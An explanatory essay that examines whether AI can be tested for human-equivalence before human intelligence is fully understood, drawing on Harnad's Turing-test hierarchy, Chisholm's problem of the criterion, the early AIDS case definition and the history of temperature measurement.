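# Can an AI be tested for human-equivalence before we know what defines human intelligence?

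## The argument and the meanings of "human-equivalent"

Human-equivalent AI is artificial intelligence that matches human intelligence in some stated respect. The more common terms are human-level AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose cognitive abilities are about as broad as a person's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take over nearly any work that now needs a human mind. His description compares AI both with the brain and with what people can do, and a system could match one without matching the other.

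One argument against human-level AI starts from the brain. In numbered form it runs:

1. Anyone who wants to build a human-equivalent AI, or to certify that an AI is human-equivalent, needs criteria for human-equivalence.
2. They must know those criteria before they run the test.
3. Only full knowledge of the human brain can supply the criteria.
4. Nobody has that knowledge.

Therefore nobody can build a human-equivalent AI, or recognise one.

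The conclusion holds only while premise 4 is true, so the argument is about the present and the near future. It gives no reason to think that human-equivalent AI is impossible in principle. Premise 2 rules out starting with a rough test and improving the criteria as researchers notice its mistakes. Premise 3 is the most important because it turns an ordinary demand for clear standards into a demand for a finished neuroscience.

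The argument has no standard author or text. It circulates in blog posts, forum threads and conversation, and people seldom spell out the premises. *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019), a blog post, is typical in making only the part of the argument about building a mind. It claims that nobody is likely to build one until people understand how natural minds work, and that a typical neuroscientist would put that understanding at least a century away. The most similar published arguments are in a 2011 magazine article by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks into steps; Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022); and an essay by the physicist David Deutsch, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form.

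Deutsch's position is related to this argument but differs from it. He holds that understanding has to come before building, but he means a philosophical understanding of how minds create new explanations. He describes the whole problem as "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". So he would accept something like premise 1 and reject premise 3. The forum post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* accepts a very strong form of premise 4 but still rejects the conclusion. It argues that scientists are unlikely to fully understand even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future, but that this doesn't make brain-inspired AGI hard to build.

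### Building and testing

Premise 1 combines two claims. The building claim is that nobody can make a human-equivalent AI without criteria for human-equivalence. The testing claim is that nobody can certify one without them. Either could be true while the other is false.

The building claim and the testing claim can each be true without the other. If minds were so intricate that only an engineer with a complete theory of the brain could make one, the building claim would be true. The testing claim would still be false if people who worked beside the finished machine for twenty years could find out that it did everything their human colleagues did. They would need no theory of the brain to do this, just as they need none to recognise ability in each other. Alternatively, engineers might arrive by trial and error at a system that matches people, while nobody has criteria good enough to prove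 it. The building claim would then be false and the testing claim true, because human-equivalent AI would exist without anyone being able to know it.

The usual counterexamples address only the claim about building. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers two. Natural selection produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding of intelligence. AI developers have made their progress using gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical settings bit by bit to reduce its errors and doesn't require the developers to understand intelligence. Both are good replies to the claim about building, but they don't help anyone determine whether a trained system is human-equivalent.

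Deutsch has tried to reconnect the two claims. In a passage that commenters discuss in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he considers whether programmers could breed an AGI by automatic selection, scoring each candidate program with the imitation game, Turing's test in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. He objects that an automatic judge would itself need the ability it was judging, so the programmers would have to know how to write an AGI before they could start. One commenter replies that biological evolution, without any such judge, produced creatures who pass the test. The commenter adds that a search needs only some information about which candidates are closer to the goal, which is far less than certainty about whether any of them has reached it.

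The point about partial information seems stronger than the one about evolution, since a defender of Deutsch can always reply that evolution had a whole planet and a few billion years to work with. The point about partial information also shows why building and testing make such different demands, because a builder can use a signal that is only roughly right, while a certifier needs grounds for saying that the system is human-equivalent. Deutsch's difficulty applies only to automatic judges, since human judges already have the target ability.

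In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch maintains that nobody can test for AGI the way one tests software, because what distinguishes people is a history of choosing their own problems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a case in which a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, even though none of it would come from neuroscience.

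### Definition, criterion, test and theory

Premise 3 looks more natural than it should if we use "criteria" loosely to mean anything that might settle what intelligence is. That loose use blurs the differences between definitions, criteria, tests and theories. A definition states what it is to be intelligent or human-equivalent. A criterion is a condition people use to decide whether something counts as either. A test is a procedure whose result people take as evidence that something meets the criterion. A theory of intelligence explains how intelligence comes about and why its parts go together.

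Writers on death have long made most of these distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, the standard view, from Bernat, Culver and Gert in 1981, has three levels: a concept of death, a criterion for determining that it has occurred, and medical tests that verify that the criterion has been met. A theory is separate from all three, and the early history of AIDS shows how much people can do without a theory.

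Doctors in the United States first described AIDS in the summer of 1981. By mid-September 1982 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, had reports of 593 cases and 243 deaths. Nobody knew the cause, but CDC's *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* gave a rule for counting cases. A case was a disease at least moderately predictive of a defect in cell-mediated immunity, in a person with no known reason for low resistance to that disease. Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer, and a rare pneumonia both qualified. CDC called this rule a "case definition", though in the terms used here it is a criterion. The tests were done in a laboratory, generally by examining tissue or growing a culture.

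CDC acknowledged that the rule left out people who had laboratory signs of immune deficiency but no symptoms, and people with only fever, weight loss or swollen glands. It also acknowledged that the rule probably included some patients whose immune systems were sound. CDC kept the rule because no reliable, cheap and widely available test existed.

By 1985 researchers had identified the virus now known as HIV as the cause of AIDS, and CDC's *Revision of the Case Definition of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome for National Reporting* added antibody tests to the rule. Several more diseases now counted if the patient tested positive, and patients were excluded if they tested negative and had normal counts of the relevant immune cells. The change reclassified less than 1% of the cases already reported. That figure slightly overstates how good the old rule was, because the epidemiologists had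 decided to keep counting only severe illness, so both versions left out mild and symptomless infections. Even so, researchers had a criterion and were testing patients against it before they had the theory, which then helped them improve the criterion, whereas Premise 3 puts the theory first.

The parallel between AIDS and intelligence is imperfect. AIDS turned out to have a single cause, which researchers could use to correct the earlier criterion. Nobody knows whether human intelligence has a single basis of that kind. If it doesn't, even a mature neuroscience may never provide a corrected criterion. But that possibility is at least as much of a problem for premise 3, which assumes that we can find what defines human intelligence by studying the brain.

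Defenders of the argument can make a stronger case using the example of death. For most of history, a few minutes without pulse, breath or response were enough to establish death, because heart, lungs and brain failed together. In the 1950s mechanical ventilators began to keep the heart and lungs going in patients whose brains had been destroyed, and the old criterion no longer gave an agreed answer. Doctors declared one patient, Jahi McMath, dead in 2013 on neurologic grounds under California law, and again in 2018 on circulatory-respiratory grounds under New Jersey law. AI could create a similar problem for intelligence. A machine may have some abilities without the others that accompany them in people, and a criterion based on the unstated assumption that they occur together would then mislead. This is a fair worry about any test designed on humans, but it does not obviously call for more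 brain science. Much of the dispute over brain death is about what death is, and facts about the patient's brain do not settle that.

### Three senses of equivalence

The term "human-equivalent" is incomplete until someone says in what respect. Three are relevant here. A system has performance equivalence if it can do what humans can do about as well as they do it, by whatever means. It has organisational equivalence if it produces that performance through the same kinds of internal processes as a human mind. It has physical equivalence if it reproduces the workings of the brain, down to some chosen level of detail.

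A pocket calculator multiplies two three-digit numbers faster and more reliably than a person, so it has at least performance equivalence on this task. A program that worked column by column, kept the carried digits in a small memory, and tended to make mistakes on the same problems as people would have a claim to organisational equivalence. Physical equivalence would require a model of the neurons that are active while a person does the multiplication.

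Inference between these meanings runs mostly in one direction. A sufficiently faithful copy of a brain, with a body to act through, should also think in the human way and perform as humans do. But the same performance can come from many different processes. A program that computes f(x) and a program that computes f(x) + 7 − 7 give the same answer to every input by different steps, and one can keep adding such detours without limit. The example also shows a weakness in the idea of organisational equivalence. Nobody would call the detour a different way of thinking, so someone has to decide which differences in process count, and at what level of detail.

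How a system reaches its answers matters, even when they are right, mainly because nobody can test it on every problem. If it solves problems roughly the way people do, that is some reason to expect it to succeed on new problems that people can solve. If its methods are very different, that inference is weaker, and more testing is needed to compensate.

Most current attempts to compare AI with people measure performance. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and explicitly ask what a system can accomplish in each, not how it does so. They take the list of faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They use brain research as a source of ideas about what to test, though they describe the field as full of unsettled debates.

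### Harnad's hierarchy

In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad generalises the imitation game into a finer scale of tests. Each test requires the candidate to be indistinguishable from a human being in a wider range of functions than the one before. The wider the range, the fewer rival designs can fit all the data.

The lowest level is t1, where the lowercase t stands for "toy". A t1 system reproduces a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess. Harnad does not count it as a proper level, because a fragment can always be distinguished from the whole, and because there are always more ways to produce a fragment than to produce everything a mind can do. In 2001 he placed all existing work on modelling the mind at this level.

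T2 is text conversation, the imitation game as people usually understand it. Harnad requires the candidate to be able to correspond with many people as a pen-pal, for a lifetime if need be. He writes that fooling 70% of judges once is scientifically meaningless. He also thinks T2 is open to a counterexample, John Searle's Chinese Room, when the candidate is only a computer running a program.

T3 adds everything else that people do in the world. The candidate is now a robot that can see, handle, sort and move among things as a person can, as well as talk about them. T3 includes T2, and Harnad suspects that T2 implicitly depends on T3, since words get their meaning from dealings with the things they are about. In his example, a pen-pal encloses a photograph or a blue object and asks for a comment, which a computer with no senses could not give. Many current AI models accept images and could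 comment on the photograph, but by Harnad's classification a system with senses is more than a pure symbol-manipulator, and it would still have to pass the rest of T3.

T4 also requires the candidate's internal microfunctions to match ours, so that its neural activity is like ours and surgeons could swap parts between it and a human being at any scale. The candidate may still be made of synthetic materials. T5 requires it to be made of the same biological molecules as a person and to match a person in every detectable physical respect.

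Harnad's main argument for T3 is a thought experiment with nine candidates, of which three reach only T3, three reach T4, and three reach T5. All nine have been your close friends for forty years, and today you learn that they are all man-made. Harnad asks which of them may now lose their civil rights. He expects the answer "none", and takes this to show that differences above T3 don't affect our judgements about minds. He adds that people judge one another without using scanners, and that although some details of the brain must be essential to having a mind and others incidental, we can't tell which are which by looking at brains alone.

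The intuition about civil rights is not decisive on its own. A person may refuse to strip the nine of their rights because a mistake would be terrible, even while doubting that all nine have minds. Harnad grants that a candidate could pass T3 without having a mind. He also asks whether a candidate has a mind, which goes further than asking whether it matches human intelligence. Someone who asks only about intelligence could accept a weaker test than T3, or one that covers different abilities.

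His view of neuroscience bears on premise 3. He allows that brain research may well help engineers reach T3 by supplying clues about what works. But T3 remains "the final arbiter", because a fact about the brain becomes evidence of a mind only after someone has checked it against function. His example is a comatose patient with a single active nucleus in the brain. A doctor can treat that activity as a sign of consciousness only because earlier patients with the same activity woke up and reported what they had heard. On this view, premise 3 has the dependence backwards, because brain measurements have to be calibrated against behaviour.

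The ladder has no level for organisational equivalence, which falls between T3 and T4. T2 and T3 require performance equivalence, with T3 covering a wider range, while T4 and T5 require physical equivalence at two levels of detail. A silicon system that remembered, inferred and planned by the same kinds of process as a person would exceed T3's requirements but fail T4, because surgeons could not transplant its parts. People who object that an AI "doesn't really think the way we do" often seem to want something between these two levels. They would not accept a robot that performed perfectly using different processes, but they would not require it to have neurons.

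### Equivalent to which human?

All three senses still require a choice of which human to compare with, because humans differ. A machine that matched a typical five-year-old would hold a conversation, recognise objects and learn new games, but would fail every school examination. One that matched the average adult would lack a surgeon's skills. Matching the best expert in each field is harder still, and no human has ever matched all people together, each at what they do best.

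In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition of AGI because the comparison class "human" is ill-defined. He says that people vary with culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no canonical set of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to combine their abilities into one measure, and no fixed allowance of time or resources. He concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and defines nothing. He also objects that humans are not general problem-solvers and routinely fail at tasks like large-scale arithmetic. This second objection counts against using humans as a standard of generality, but it doesn't prevent us from asking whether a machine matches them.

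A natural reply to the main objection is that test designers can specify whom the AI is compared with, and researchers now do this in different ways. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions. The AI's score on each of ten faculties is then placed within the distribution of human scores. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

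*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in designing research experiments, compares AI systems with experts. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. The standard for each task is the best human attempt. The overall "human" standard is therefore a composite, and an AI could fall short of it while outperforming every individual who took part.

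A third proposal goes as wide as possible. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that claims of human-level performance depend on whichever people were easy to recruit, often graduate students or online workers. They want to use the whole world population. If p is the share of all living people who would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is

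L = −log_B(p),

where B is a base that they set separately for each ability. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they take results from existing tests such as the PISA school surveys and ask a language model to estimate the worldwide rate, allowing for age, schooling, health, language and so on. In their checks on subgroups with known results, the errors of the best versions were low. It is a little uncomfortable, all the same, that a ruler for comparing AI with people should rest partly on an AI's estimate of what people can do.

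Stipulation largely answers Majumdar's objection, by his own standards. He thinks claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, until their terms are specified. He writes the completed form as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is a distribution over those tasks, Π is a measure of performance and B is a resource budget (a different B from the base above). A claim of human-equivalence must also specify which people the system is compared with. Once all of these are specified, the claim is definite and can be true or false. But stipulation cannot show that one choice of people is the right one, so two careful teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake.

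This creates a difficulty for premise 3 that advances in neuroscience would not remove. Even with a complete account of every human brain, scientists would have to choose whose brain to compare the machine with, on which tasks, and how close a match is close enough. Those choices depend on what the comparison is for. An employer, a regulator and a cognitive scientist might reasonably make them differently, and no fact about the brain would show that any of them had chosen wrongly.

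### Where premise 3 is plausible

For physical equivalence, premise 3 is close to true by definition. If a machine must reproduce the workings of the brain, nobody can state that standard in detail without knowing what those workings are. But "full knowledge" is still too strong a requirement. The standard covers the brain only down to a chosen level, and checking a match does not require understanding. A technician can compare a copy of an unfamiliar device with the original, part by part, without knowing how either works.

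The premise is partly right for organisational equivalence, because we have to know something about how people think to say that a machine thinks in the same way. Much of that knowledge can come from psychology, through the errors people make, the time they take and the order in which they learn things, and it need not include how cells work. How much is enough depends on how detailed the comparison has to be, and there is no agreement on that.

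Premise 3 is weakest for performance equivalence. The criterion here is a list of what people can do and how well they do it, which we can learn by observing and measuring them. The 24 experts in *TasteVal* set a bar without anyone examining their brains. Most predictions of human-level AI rely on this sense of equivalence, since the hopes and fears about such systems mostly concern what they could do. Premise 3 is plausible for brain copies, but anyone using the argument against these predictions needs a separate reason to think that a list of performances, however long, would omit something essential that only studying the brain could reveal.

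## Whether a definition must come before recognition and measurement

According to premise 2, researchers must know the criteria for human-equivalence before they test for it. This premise rests on a more general idea that nobody can recognise or measure a thing without first knowing what it is. The idea is partly right, because anyone who runs a test should write down the pass mark beforehand. Otherwise they may be tempted to move it after seeing the result, as both sides in arguments about AI accuse each other of doing. But a tester can fix a criterion in advance without knowing that it is the correct one. Premise 2 therefore rules out testing AI only if it also requires testers to know that their criterion is correct.

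### Meno's paradox and the Socratic fallacy

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written around 385 BC, Socrates and Meno try to define virtue. After several failures, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would know that he had found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma in which nobody can search for anything, because they either know it already or don't know what to look for. This is very nearly premise 2, with "human-equivalent AI" in place of "virtue".

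Socrates replies with a myth, in which souls learned everything before birth and only need reminding, and then with a demonstration. He asks an enslaved boy who knows no geometry how long the sides of a square must be to give it twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy guesses four feet, which gives an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then guesses three feet, which gives nine. After a lot of prompting, he arrives at the diagonal of the original square.

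Even if we ignore the myth, the boy's example is useful. He knew what area the new square had to have, so he could reject two wrong answers before he found the right line. Virtue is a harder case because Socrates and Meno lack such a criterion. Human-equivalence is more like virtue, at least until someone specifies the tasks and the people to compare with.

In several dialogues Socrates seems to insist on having the definition first. He says in *Meno* that he cannot know whether virtue is teachable while he doesn't know what it is, just as someone with no idea who Meno is could not know whether Meno is rich. In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach called this demand the "Socratic fallacy". As Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes him, Geach found two assumptions in it:

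- (A) If you know that you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for applying it.
- (B) It is no use trying to arrive at the meaning of a term by giving examples.

Myles Burnyeat, in *Explorations in Ancient and Modern Philosophy Volume 2*, explains why, if you need a criterion to recognize examples of something, you cannot use examples to define it. Without the criterion you cannot be sure that your examples are genuine, so you cannot safely build a definition on them.

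Geach objected that people know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms they use. But he thought a discussion was futile unless people agreed about either the examples or the criterion. If they agree about the examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree about the criterion, they can use it to judge an example. People arguing about an AI system may disagree about both the system and the standard, but they agree about enough other cases to meet Geach's condition. For example, everyone accepts that an ordinary adult has the general ability of a person and that a pocket calculator does not.

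Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held (A). Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith read him as making a weaker claim, that without a definition you can't judge *in general* which things are beautiful or virtuous, although you may still know some instances. Wolfsdorf argues that the texts don't support this reading and that Plato did intend the strong principle. Whatever Plato intended, the weak principle is much more believable, and it provides the best version of premise 2. People can recognise the clear cases unaided but need a criterion for the unclear ones, and an AI that outdoes experts at some tasks while failing at others that a child can do is a very unclear case. This is a good reason to want a criterion, but not to think that it has to come before any recognition of instances, since researchers could develop it by studying the clear cases.

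*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends the strong principle, that nobody without a definition has knowledge of the examples, by appealing to what Plato meant by knowledge. His word *episteme* implies being able to explain what one knows. In that sense the principle is true but harmless, because people without a definition can still have true beliefs about the examples. Burnyeat takes a similar view and points out that these beliefs allow a Socratic conversation to get anywhere. Whether a certificate of human-equivalence requires a definition therefore depends on what we want from it. A certifier who must explain why the machine is intelligent needs a theory of intelligence, but an employer deciding whether to give it a job needs only good grounds for believing that it can do the work.

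### The problem of the criterion

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived a more general form of the puzzle. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) borrows Descartes's comparison of examining our beliefs to sorting a pile of apples. Sorting apples is easy because we already know how good ones look and taste. To sort true beliefs from false ones, we need a reliable method. But to find out whether a method is reliable, we have to check that it picks out the true beliefs, which requires already knowing which ones they are. Chisholm calls this circle "the wheel".

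Chisholm divides the problem into two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know it. For AI, the corresponding questions are which systems are human-equivalent and what the criteria for human-equivalence are. He describes three possible responses.

The sceptic holds that each question needs an answer to the other first, so we can answer neither. If the sceptic is right, nobody could recognise a human-equivalent machine. But a defender of the argument in this report can't rely on scepticism, because Premise 3 assumes that knowledge of the brain would break this circle, and scepticism rules that out. The sceptic would doubt a finished neuroscience as much as a benchmark, and would ask how the neuroscientists knew that their criterion was the right one.

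The methodist starts with a criterion and uses it to sort the cases. Chisholm's example is empiricism, which accepts a belief only if it has the right connection to sense experience. He objects that such a criterion is sweeping and arbitrary, and that David Hume's use of it rejected most good beliefs, leaving people with knowledge of their own sensations but not of trees or houses.

Some attempts to measure machine intelligence start with a definition, as the methodist does. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* opens with the problem that nobody really knows what intelligence is. It then collects informal definitions from experts, extracts their essential features and turns them into a mathematical measure for arbitrary machines. This is less arbitrary than Chisholm's objection suggests, since the experts presumably had actual people in mind when they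 wrote their definitions. But the measure will also leave out whatever they overlooked.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers the objection that its measure merely redefines the word "intelligence" by saying that there is no agreed definition to depart from. It adds that if intelligence is a natural kind, the formula measures it, and if not, the formula still measures a real physical quantity that is useful in explanations. But intelligence could be a natural kind and the formula could still measure something else.

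Premise 3 is methodist too. A complete account of the brain would cover breathing, sleep and balance as well as reasoning, so someone would have to say which parts of the brain matter for intelligence. The obvious way is to see which parts are active when people do things that everyone already counts as intelligent. The brain-based criterion would then depend on recognising instances of intelligence before the criterion is known, which premise 2 rules out.

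Particularism, which Chisholm prefers, starts with the cases. We fit our criteria to the apples we already know to be good or bad. G. E. Moore, for example, held up his hand, said he knew it was a hand, and concluded that any philosophical theory implying otherwise must be wrong. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argue about current language models in roughly this way, from clear cases. Typical adults match typical adults, whatever intelligence turns out to be, so human-equivalence has some indisputable positive cases. This makes it an easier subject for a particularist than knowledge is.

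Many different criteria fit all the easy cases. "Can hold a sensible conversation" and "can learn an unfamiliar office job within a month" both include the typical adult and exclude the calculator. But a chatbot might meet only the first, and then we couldn't use the easy cases to choose between the two criteria.

Chisholm concedes that his answer begs the question against the other two, and he thinks that every answer does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes later attempts to do better. Paul Moser starts from considered judgements about cases but is willing to revise them. Coherentists start with both judgements about cases and beliefs about criteria, and adjust both until they fit. A sceptic can still object that both approaches assume something at the outset. For testing AI, it matters more whether such adjustment works in practice, and the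 histories of gold and temperature are evidence that it can.

### Gold and fool's gold

Saul Kripke, in his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in his 1975 essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", explained how people can use a word correctly for centuries before anyone can define what it stands for. Their account concerns natural kinds, groupings such as gold, water and tigers that do not depend on human classification. On this view, people attach the word "gold" to samples, and the word then applies to anything that is the same kind of stuff. Colour and softness help people recognise gold, but a substance is gold because of its underlying structure, which scientists may discover much later. In this case, they found that every gold atom has 79 protons.

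Assayers had been testing gold since antiquity, but physicists worked out what gold is in the modern sense only in the twentieth century. Assayers rubbed a piece of metal on a dark stone and compared the streak with one from known gold. They also melted the metal with lead in a furnace, where the lead and other base metals oxidised and separated from the gold and silver. These tests worked, so people could know that a coin was gold before anyone could define gold in the modern sense, which shows that recognition does not always require a definition.

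An early test could still give the wrong answer. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, is yellow and shiny enough to pass for gold by eye. Kripke uses it to show that a substance can have the features people first used to identify gold without being gold. But a hammer shatters pyrites and flattens gold, so people could tell the two apart with a better test long before they had a theory of atoms.

This account doesn't specify which similarity makes something "the same kind as this sample", and that gap matters a great deal for AI. A gold ring resembles a silver ring in being made of precious metal, and a brass ring in being yellow. Putnam answers that things of the same kind share their important physical properties, and he accepts that which properties are important depends on our interests. One of his examples is jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They have different compositions,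 but people kept calling both jade.

The samples of human intelligence are people, who all hold conversations, learn from a few examples and have neurons, among other things. Someone who thinks that "intelligence" works like "gold" will suspect that a machine without the right inner structure is not intelligent, however well it performs. But the word might work more like "clock", which applies equally to devices with pendulums and devices with quartz crystals. Neuroscience could fully describe the structure that people share without settling which of these words "intelligence" resembles. Pointing at samples therefore does not decide between performance, organisational and physical equivalence.

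### How scientists learned to measure temperature

Assayers wanted to know whether something was gold and how pure it was. Measuring temperature was harder, because scientists had to construct a numerical scale for a quantity they could not define or observe directly. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is the standard philosophical history of how they did it.

People first judged temperature by touch. From about 1600, experimenters had thermoscopes, devices in which a fluid expanded when warmed. A thermoscope could show that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. People trusted it because it mostly agreed with what they felt, but it could also correct what they felt. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, describes someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water. The first hand feels cool and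 the second feels warm, but the thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the lukewarm water. Chang's "principle of respect" is that a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough but can still correct it.

**Fixed points.** A numerical temperature scale needs benchmarks that are always at the same temperature. Early proposals included a candle flame, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the heat of human blood. Boiling water looked better, but when the Royal Society set up a committee on it in 1776, the boiling points marked on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure explained part of the difference. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air also affected boiling. After he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, the water reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before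 boiling explosively.

*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) quotes Chang's conclusion that fixed points which do not occur naturally "must be manufactured". Experimenters found that the steam above boiling water was steadier than the water, so they put the thermometer in the steam and specified the pressure and the type of vessel. This worked partly because ordinary air happens to be dusty. In the 1880s John Aitken showed that steam without dust could cool below the normal boiling point without condensing. For a century, people had been using a reliable benchmark without knowing one of the main reasons it was reliable.

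**The circle.** Suppose that you mark a thermometer at 0 and 100 and divide the space between into equal steps. You have assumed that the fluid expands evenly. Different fluids give different results: when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26. Chang's name for the difficulty is the problem of nomic measurement. We want a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only Y, such as the height of a column of fluid. We therefore need a law

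X = f(Y),

and to check f by experiment we would have to know the values of X already. This is the problem of the criterion in a laboratory.

De Luc tried to find out which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and he could calculate the temperature for other proportions in the same way. Where his calculation gave 40.0, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. John Dalton objected that De Luc had assumed each extra degree requires the same amount of heat, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

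**Comparability.** In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove that any fluid expanded evenly, and asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers disagreed by several degrees. When the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, differing by no more than about 0.3°C over a range of more than 300 degrees when Regnault varied the density of the air inside them.

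Regnault's test needed almost no assumptions about the nature of heat, but it could only rule out types of thermometer. As NYU's notes on this chapter point out, several types might each have given consistent readings but disagreed with one another, or every type might have failed. In either case, he would have had no clear result.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then proposed an absolute temperature scale based on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, and revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy. Thomson and Joule's experiments helped connect this abstract scale to real gas thermometers. The theory depended on measurements from imperfect instruments, and scientists then used the theory to correct those instruments.

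Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. NYU's notes compare it with Newton's method for solving an equation f(x) = 0, in which one starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it using

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ).

Newton's method can reach an accurate answer from a poor first guess. Applied to f(x) = x² − 2 to find the square root of 2, it goes from a guess of 1 to 1.5, 1.4167 and then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. But with f(x) = x³ − 2x + 2 and a first guess of 0, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Whether repeated correction converges depends on the problem, and for temperature, people found out only by trying.

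Scientists had to find a reliable way to measure temperature again each time they extended the scale. Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury kept contracting regularly down to that point. Claude Pouillet later used an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, which agreed on about −40°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by the shrinkage of clay, and his numbers were far too high. According to Chang, as quoted in NYU's notes, the methods that Wedgwood's critics preferred were no better established than Wedgwood's, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

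The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* draws from Chang and Bas van Fraassen the lesson that scientists could not have answered either "what is temperature?" or "what counts as measuring it?" without addressing the other, but they could improve both answers together. Premise 2 treats this mutual dependence as a barrier to answering either question.

Thomas Kuhn's view of measurement is more favourable to premise 2. He argued that scientists usually accept a theory long before they have quantitative methods for testing it, and that they judge new instruments by the theory. Dalton's law of chemical proportions at first conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law was right. If intelligence is like this, precise measurement may have to wait for a theory. But those chemists relied on a provisional theory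 and had weighed things usefully before they had it, so Kuhn's view does not support requiring complete knowledge in advance.

### Whether intelligence can be measured in the same way

Two things made this history possible. Ice and steam behave nearly the same everywhere once experimenters control the conditions, so people in different countries could check one another's work. Readings also came to agree across instruments that relied on different physical effects and so were unlikely to share the same errors. Romero and colleagues cite temperature as a precedent and see no objection in principle to treating cognitive capabilities similarly. Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, also find parallels between the history of temperature and measurement in psychology.

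Stable benchmarks seem achievable, with some work. A typical adult's skill at arithmetic depends on schooling, so it can change between generations, unlike the melting point of ice. But the boiling point of water also varied until people specified the pressure and the vessel, and the defined sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose would fix the human benchmark in a similar way. Testers also have to keep the AI system's version and the wording of the questions constant, since developers update these systems and a reworded question can change the answer.

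Agreement between instruments is worse. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI evaluation as a "wild-west" in which researchers mostly cannot compare results. In 1693 Edmond Halley made much the same complaint about thermometers, which each workman marked by his own standard "without any agreement or reference to one another". The comparison is mildly encouraging because thermometry overcame this problem, although it took more than a century.

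Intelligence tests also differ from thermometers in a deeper way, which time may not change. Regnault's test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong. But if an AI does brilliantly on a test of mathematical proof and badly on a test of planning a day's errands, both tests may be right, because they measure different abilities, so the disagreement doesn't show which test to reject. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which is part of what makes IQ tests useful, but this may not hold for machines.

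Philosophers have raised this doubt about many social and psychological concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt's view that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects to measure on a single scale. They recommend a table of indices, or different measures for different purposes. Joel Michell goes further and complains that psychologists have never seriously tested whether the attributes they measure are quantities. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that statistical models of test answers test this indirectly. General intelligence could easily be like poverty, in which case successive corrections would have no single number to converge on.

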